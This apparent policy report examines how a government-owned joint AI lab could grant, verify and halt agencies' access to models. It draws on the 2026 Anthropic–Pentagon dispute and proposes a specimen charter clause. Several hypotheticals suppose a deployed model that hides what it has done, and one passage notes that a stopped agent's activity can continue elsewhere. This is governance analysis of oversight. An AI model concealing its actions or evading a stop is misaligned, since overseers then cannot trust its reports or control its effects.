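Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns training, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Governments would trace existing chips and bring them into facilities where monitors could watch their use. The monitors would first work out whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

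At a joint lab, this would catch an agency that was secretly retraining its copy of a model. It would not distinguish a search of the agency's own grid from a search of a neighbour's, because both involve running a finished model. A hidden data centre would also be harder to find if it only ran a model for a few dozen analysts, since it might need hundreds of chips instead of many thousands. Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification could leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. They would use interviews, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to get evidence that chips can't provide.

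Two technical tools could narrow the gap. With *confidential computing*, a chip decrypts a request only inside a protected area and signs a statement identifying the software it is running. An agency could check this statement before sending anything, and the lab's technicians would never see the text. But everyone would have to trust the chip's maker, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection. A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a computer followed certain steps, without revealing the data it worked on. A member could use one to prove that an answer came from the approved version of a model. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which probably rules it out for everyday use of a frontier model. Both tools can show which model ran, but neither can show an analyst's reason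 for running it.

Rivals might at least be able to build such tools together. Bucknall and colleagues find that verification methods may be one of the better areas for cooperation, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked jointly on nuclear verification. They also warn that a partner could hide a back door in shared equipment. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, deals with this problem by letting the observed country inspect the visiting aircraft before it takes off or provide its own. An agency could inspect the lab's meter in the same way before connecting it to a classified network.

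### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these checks depend on a government accepting limits on its secret work from the organisation that supplies the model. The United States government refused such limits in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic kept these two prohibitions because, it argued, Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on citizens.

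Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

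Fear of exposing secrets can't explain much of this, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. The government's complaints were mostly about who decides how Claude may be used. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

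A joint lab's rules could provoke both complaints. An agency that had to call the lab for permission in the middle of an operation would resent the lab as much as it resented Anthropic, so any permission should be given beforehand. Questions afterwards are harder to avoid, because sealed logs and inspectors are meant to make them possible. A government that took one executive's question as a sign of disloyalty might react the same way to a judge who asked for a log.

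Anthropic sued in two courts, under two laws, with different results. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under a 2010 procurement law, which deals with adversaries who might sabotage a system. The judge found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of an adversary. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier.

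On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The majority read that law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

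Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition. The rulings conflict more directly on free speech. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticism, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

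The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence system, had moved months earlier. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026) reports that the BBC learned in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change took about seven months. Michael concluded that the department should never again depend on a single model.

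Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

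The Pentagon may have objected more to Anthropic than to the limits it insisted on. Scientific American reports that OpenAI signed a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and later added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. The NSA also kept using Anthropic's Mythos under its "experimental" permission. This is one government in one bitter dispute, so it is weak evidence of how Japan or the Netherlands would behave.

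### How a lab owned by states differs

A joint lab could offer a government reciprocal limits, which Anthropic could not. When Anthropic asked the Pentagon to give up two uses, no foreign army gave up anything in return. Under a charter, the United States would agree not to use the model against its partners' networks, and the partners would accept the same rule towards the United States. A state may tolerate inspection of its own facilities if the other members are inspected too and it can take part in inspecting them.

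Hegseth's complaint about limits set by a supplier would also be weaker if the limits came from a treaty that the member had ratified. But a future defence secretary might find it worse to answer to eight foreign governments than to one company in San Francisco. Founders can reduce this problem by fixing the limits in advance and wording them narrowly, because vague terms such as "peaceful purposes" have left much room for argument.

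An agency would find it harder to leave a joint lab than to drop Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to replace Anthropic, but members of a joint lab might have promised not to train frontier models of their own. An agency that disliked the lab's checks might therefore accept them, but it might also evade them or press its government to demand a copy of the weights.

American law could also constrain the lab. The appeals court read the 2018 law to mean that a supplier whose training makes a model refuse certain military uses can be a supply chain risk, even if its motives are good. A joint lab that trained its models to respect the charter would be doing much the same thing. The United States might therefore blacklist the lab, despite holding most of its votes, unless Congress exempted limits that the country had accepted by treaty. If an American company built the models under contract,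 Washington could pressure the company instead. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a single supplier, and the same threat could force the lab's contractor to choose between its own government's orders and the rules of its other eight clients.

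## Which access rules could a joint lab adopt, and what happens to agencies in a halt?

A government that joins the lab will want to know how long its agencies must wait for a model and who can end their access. The founders could count all operational use by members as deployment, or none of it. They could set a separate vote and conditions for member access, or exempt a list of purposes. They could also allow urgent use immediately and let it expire unless the members confirm it.

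Three hypothetical situations show how these rules differ. In the first, a tax office wants help sorting taxpayers' letters. In the second, attackers are shutting down a member's ports, and its cyber agency asks for the model on a Friday night. In the third, the lab's testers find that a model already in use sometimes hides what it has done, and the members vote for a halt. In all three, all access is hosted, deployment requires two thirds of the votes and a halt requires one third, and the board meets every two months but can hold an emergency session within three days.

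### Five rules for member access

If all operational use counts as deployment, as the four tests proposed earlier imply, every agency needs a two-thirds vote before it starts using a model. Smaller members gain most, because no partner can use a model operationally without wide agreement. But the tax office may wait two months for a fairly harmless service, and the cyber agency gets no help until the emergency session. The rule would also overload the board. If nine members each sent ten requests a year, a board that met six times a year would have 15 requests per meeting. At half an hour each, these would take seven and a half hours, and members would probably start approving them unread. A government could exploit this by requesting approval for a use as broad as "public administration". It could also delay a partner's tax service to win a concession on an unrelated issue, such as fishing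 rights.

If use by member governments does not count as deployment, all their agencies, from the tax office to the cyber agency, can start using a new model immediately. Members with the most analysts and chips would gain the most. The safety risk is high because a vote to halt deployment would not apply to any member's agencies. The exemption would also give governments a reason to vote against public release, since their agencies would lose an advantage once everyone else had the model. In MacAskill's design, the United States could block the release alone and keep using the model in the meantime. A member could also extend the exemption to a state-owned bank or an arms contractor by declaring it part of its government.

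The lab could instead treat member access as a separate class of decision, with a quicker vote and fixed conditions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests something similar for a project run by the US government. The project's board would decide lower-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and keep supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible. It could also approve internal use of a model for some purposes and not others. Hosted access for a tax office is easy to end, so a simple majority within a week seems enough. Where votes follow equity, approval should also require the agreement of more than half of the members, because otherwise the largest member could approve access for its own agencies alone.

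Under this rule, agencies get a predictable wait and smaller members keep a say. But a model too risky for the public might stay with governments for years, because governments that already had access would feel little pressure to finish the safety work. A member could also ask for forty users, then forty more, with each request too small to argue about. A limit on each member's total users and computing power would prevent that.

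A list of exempt purposes would suit agencies whose work is easy to foresee. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a technical body may exempt AI training for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and any member of the governing council can veto an exemption. A joint lab might list "defending a member's own networks", which would let the cyber agency start at once. However, the founders would write the list before they had seen the models. A flaw that an agency finds in its own country's port cranes could also help it attack the same cranes abroad. A member could stretch "own networks" to cover its contractors' systems, or even a foreign server that its spies had taken over.

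The remaining rule allows urgent access immediately but ends it unless the members confirm it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits on training immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Tightening a limit by mistake would set research back a month. A joint lab would be loosening a limit, so seven days would be safer than 30 because a mistake would put a dangerous model into use.

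The urgent rule helps a member under attack, but it doesn't help agencies with routine work, such as the tax office. A government could exploit the rule by declaring one emergency after another, or by claiming the same emergency for a different agency each time. The limit should therefore apply to the member as a whole. If a member had to wait 90 days after each period of urgent access, it could get at most 28 days of access a year without a vote.

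| Rule | Tax office | Attack on the ports | Halt after dangerous tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operational use is deployment | Waits up to two months | Waits up to three days | Covers every agency |
| No member use is deployment | Starts at once | Starts at once | Covers no member agency |
| Member access has its own vote | Starts within a week if members agree | Waits up to a week, unless members vote sooner | Covers agencies only if the conditions say so |
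| Listed purposes are exempt | Waits up to two months, unless its work is on the list | Starts at once on its own networks | Covers the tax office but may miss the cyber agency |
| Urgent access expires unless confirmed | Waits up to two months | Starts at once, for seven days | Covers both, unless a member can declare a new emergency |

No single rule works well in all three situations, but the founders can combine rules. They can treat every operational use as deployment, so that a halt always applies to it, and still allow different uses to start in different ways. The tax office could then get a quick vote and the cyber agency could get an urgent start, but neither could keep using the model after a halt.

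### Three kinds of halt

The members also have to decide what a halt does. The lab can *end all access*, so that every login stops working. It can *freeze* access, which lets current users keep the version they have but admits no new users, versions or tasks. Or it can *wind down* access by giving each agency a deadline to stop.

The best choice depends on why the members called the halt. If they are worried about the lab's next model, they can freeze the current one with little disruption to the agencies. A freeze is the wrong choice if the current model hides what it has done, because the agencies would keep using the model that failed the test. Winding down suits a fault that does harm slowly, such as a small bias in advice on benefit claims. If the model might act against the people using it, the lab should end access at once, because the model could do damage during even a week's notice.

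The lab also has finer controls. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews ways to govern models in use, describes providers slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring one version with notice, or closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. Some companies already offer some of these controls. A joint lab could also take away the model's tools first. The cyber agency could still ask the model about a piece of code, but the model could no longer change settings at the port.

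A joint lab could also move everyone back to an earlier version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that a company policy that mentions both this step and full removal from the market needs more detail on what would trigger a pause. If a joint lab's charter had the same gap, the members would have to argue about the trigger during the emergency.

None of these controls works on systems that others build from released or leaked weights, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out.

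Even with hosted access, closing the logins may not stop everything the model has started. *The Law of Stop* warns that when someone stops an AI agent at one point, its activity may continue elsewhere. If the model has installed a program that reroutes the port's network traffic every night, the program will keep running until the port's engineers find it. The EU AI Act requires a stop function that brings high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state". For a half-repaired port, reaching a safe state could mean restoring the old settings, switching to manual control or finishing the repair, and the lab would not know which.

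Existing rules also give little guidance on how a halt should end. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

In June 2026 the United States banned foreign users from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the method, and access returned in stages until 1 July. A charter could require the same sequence of a named fault, evidence of a fix and a gradual return of access. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, before a paused training run resumes.

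### Why public services raise a different problem

An intelligence service that loses a model usually loses speed and insight, but its analysts can go back to older methods, and its government accepted the risk when it asked for access. People who call a health service's advice line never agreed to that risk, may not know that a model answers them, and cannot arrange a substitute on the day it stops.

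Suppose the line answers 60,000 questions a day, 1,200 of them urgent, and the health service has kept enough nurses to answer 20,000 (all figures here are invented). If the model stops overnight and the nurses take questions in the order they arrive, about 800 urgent ones go unanswered on the first day. If one in a hundred of those leads to serious harm, the halt harms eight people that day. If the model gives a seriously harmful answer to one question in 10,000, keeping it in use harms six people a day. Ending access would do more harm than the fault unless the fault affected more than one answer in 7,500.

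The balance would shift within days, once the health service could put urgent questions first. Nurses could then answer all the urgent questions, so the halt would do less harm, while the model's fault would remain. This supports a wind-down of days rather than months. This reasoning also assumes that somebody knows how often the model goes wrong, which is hard to measure if the model hides what it does. A nurse should therefore check every answer before a patient sees it during the wind-down.

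A charter should grant agencies extra time based on who a sudden stop would hurt, regardless of whether the agency is civilian or military. Some public services can stop suddenly without much harm. A tax office, for example, can answer letters late, except perhaps in the week before a filing deadline. Some security work can't stop safely, such as when a cyber agency is halfway through repairing a port's computer systems.

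### How far governments depend on AI models

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from the US government's removal of Claude in 2026. The government acted for political reasons, not because of a fault in the model, but agencies faced much the same practical problem as in a halt. The order required most agencies to stop using the technology immediately and gave the Pentagon, whose military platforms already contained it, six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

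Claude had spread widely by then. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that a 2025 agreement had made it available across all three branches of government. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* describes a review of 20 agencies' lists of AI uses, and about half of the lists mentioned Claude or Anthropic. That is almost certainly an undercount, because the lists leave out uses in national security and most research.

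Some agencies replaced Claude without much trouble, though a quick replacement can be a worse one. About 100 Treasury engineers had used Claude to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they moved easily to other tools. The State Department had built its chatbot, which thousands of staff use, to run on several models. But the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the older GPT-4.1, which left the chatbot with information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*.

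An immediate halt can disrupt an agency's work even when another model is available. When the health department told employees to stop using Claude, thousands had only a few hours to save their work, and some lost chats and code, an official told The Hill (*‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo*, 2026). An employee at the Food and Drug Administration, which belongs to the department, said the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Google's Gemini was already available in the agency's own AI tool, but the employee doubted that it could do the same scientific work, and staff had spent a year learning to write prompts for Claude.

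The Department of Veterans Affairs' case is closer to the cyber agency's. It used Claude in its cybersecurity centre to help review possible incidents, and did not answer FedScoop's questions about phasing the model out.

Replacement took longest at the Pentagon. In March its AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters story that Air Force Times ran as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The targeting and intelligence system Maven contained many workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, so its supplier had to rebuild parts of the software. Meanwhile, staff did some of Claude's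 data work by hand in Microsoft Excel.

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) notes that it finished more than a month after its own deadline and that nobody explained the delay. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Seven months is much less than the contractor's estimate, probably because other suppliers were ready and the defence secretary was pushing hard. The new models may be better for some work. Vincent reports that under secretary Emil Michael told reporters Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to say so. Members of a joint lab might have no other suppliers ready, so replacement could take longer.

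Agencies also become more dependent as they retire their older systems. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them. The next withdrawal could therefore be harder than the last. But none of these accounts describes a public service collapsing or a patient being harmed. Most of the known civilian uses were drafting, summarising and coding, so they are weak evidence of how a halt would affect an advice line with millions of callers.

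A halt may also end sooner than agencies expect. GSA, the agency that buys technology for much of the US government, removed Anthropic's models on 27 February and restored them after a court order on 26 March. An agency that had deleted its prompts and connections in between would have had to rebuild them, so agencies should keep theirs during a halt, even though they can't use them.

### Dependence and the vote to halt

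The more a country's agencies rely on a model, the more evidence its government will want before it votes for a halt. Suppose a fault could cause €20 billion of damage over the next month, and a month without the model would cost a member €50 million. The member gains from a halt if the chance of that damage is above 0.25 per cent. Two years later, its health and tax services also use the model, and a month without it would cost €1 billion. A halt is now worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 5 per cent. The government is no longer persuaded to vote for a halt by warning signs that would once have been enough, although the fault is just as dangerous.

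With a one-third threshold, the third of members that depend least on a model can halt it without persuading the rest. This protection weakens if all members get access together and come to depend on the model at about the same time. Making halts less harmful would be better than raising the threshold as use spreads, because a rising threshold would make the most widely used models the hardest to stop.

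The lab could require each agency to name a fallback before it gets access, and to work without the model for a day twice a year. The fallback could be staff, an older model or another supplier's model. The health service would then find out before a halt whether its nurses could manage without the model. Drills and spare staff cost money, and governments may try to cut them once a model has worked well for a year. An older model from the same lab may share the fault that caused the halt, so services on which lives depend need a fallback from outside the lab.

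A halt could begin without a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff pause a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. She acknowledges that someone could misuse this power to sabotage the project. At a joint lab, the head of testing could suspend a model for 72 hours, which would give governments time to meet and vote on whether to extend the halt. By then, their agencies would already have begun to cope with it.

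Government staff may still resist a halt. Air Force Times quotes one federal agency's chief information officer, who planned to delay removing Claude in the hope of a settlement. An agency with hosted access could not delay the lab's shutdown this way, but it could press its government to vote against the halt.

### Could existing uses continue?

The MIRI agreement would avoid much of this disruption. It would stop the training of more powerful models but preserve access to "current, safe AI applications". This rule would suit a joint lab if the halt were prompted by concerns about its next model. The lab would stop training, and the tax office and the advice line would keep using current models without interruption.

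It fits badly when the model in use causes the halt, because the existing application is then the danger. Scher and colleagues recognise this limit and argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a model could already cause a catastrophe in use, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would take more invasive measures than their framework focuses on.

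The word "safe" is still useful in an access rule. If a test reveals hidden behaviour in the current model, that model can no longer be called safe, but an earlier model that passes the same test could stay in service. A charter should therefore let members halt training separately from use. It should also allow the lab to train a repair during a halt, as Anthropic did in June, because members would need the repair before they could resume.

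### A specimen clause

A short clause on member access might read as follows:

1. A member agency's operational use of a model is deployment, whatever the agency calls it. The lab provides the model only through hosted access, and only after testers have reported to all members.
2. An agency may start when a majority of the votes and more than half of the members approve its task, number of users, end date and fallback. Members vote within seven days of the request.
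3. Members may approve kinds of routine work in advance by the same vote. The director may then admit agencies that do this work.
4. If an attack on a member is under way, the director may admit its agency at once to defend networks that the member has registered. This access ends after seven days unless members confirm it under paragraph 2. The member must then wait 90 days before it uses this paragraph again.
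5. The head of testing may halt a model for 72 hours, and one third of the votes may extend the halt. A halt covers every agency. Access ends at once unless this would endanger people. In that case, the agency may follow a wind-down plan that members have approved, for at most 14 days, and a person must check every result.
6. After a halt, agencies recheck any work that the fault may have affected. Access resumes by a two-thirds vote once the lab has shown that it has corrected the fault.

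The cyber agency in the opening case only suspects that intruders are in the power grid. This probably doesn't count as an attack under way, so paragraph 2 applies to its forty analysts. If the agency asks for access on Monday, the members must vote by the following Monday, about seven weeks before the board's next meeting. The agency has to say that it wants to find and repair flaws in its own grid, but it doesn't have to say where it found strange code. If the intruders start switching off the power on Wednesday, the director can give the analysts access that evening.

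The urgent route works only if the member has registered the grid's networks. Companies own many power grids, so the government would need to arrange registration with them beforehand. The director would also have little evidence of an ongoing attack beyond the agency's word. An agency could exaggerate, but its access would last only a week, and its country could not use the urgent route again for three months.

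The ordinary route is weaker when one member holds most of the votes. In MacAskill's design, the United States could not approve its own agencies' requests alone, but it could block a Dutch request. The founders could remove this veto by giving each member one vote. The United States would then have only one of nine votes on how to use computers it had mostly paid for, and it might refuse to join.

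Suppose the members approve the request and, three weeks later, a test shows that the model sometimes hides what it has done. The head of testing halts the model, and the members extend the halt. The analysts lose access halfway through replacing the grid's control software. Their wind-down plan might allow them up to 14 more days, but finishing the job with a model that sometimes hides its actions could leave the grid less safe than before. They should restore the old settings by hand if they can without cutting the power.

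The agency also has to recheck the work it has already done. If the model helped with 600 repairs and an engineer can check five a day, twelve engineers need ten working days. They can use the lab's logs to find changes the model made through its connection, but not changes an analyst copied and installed by hand. During those two weeks, the intruders may still be in the grid, and the agency can use only its fallback against them.
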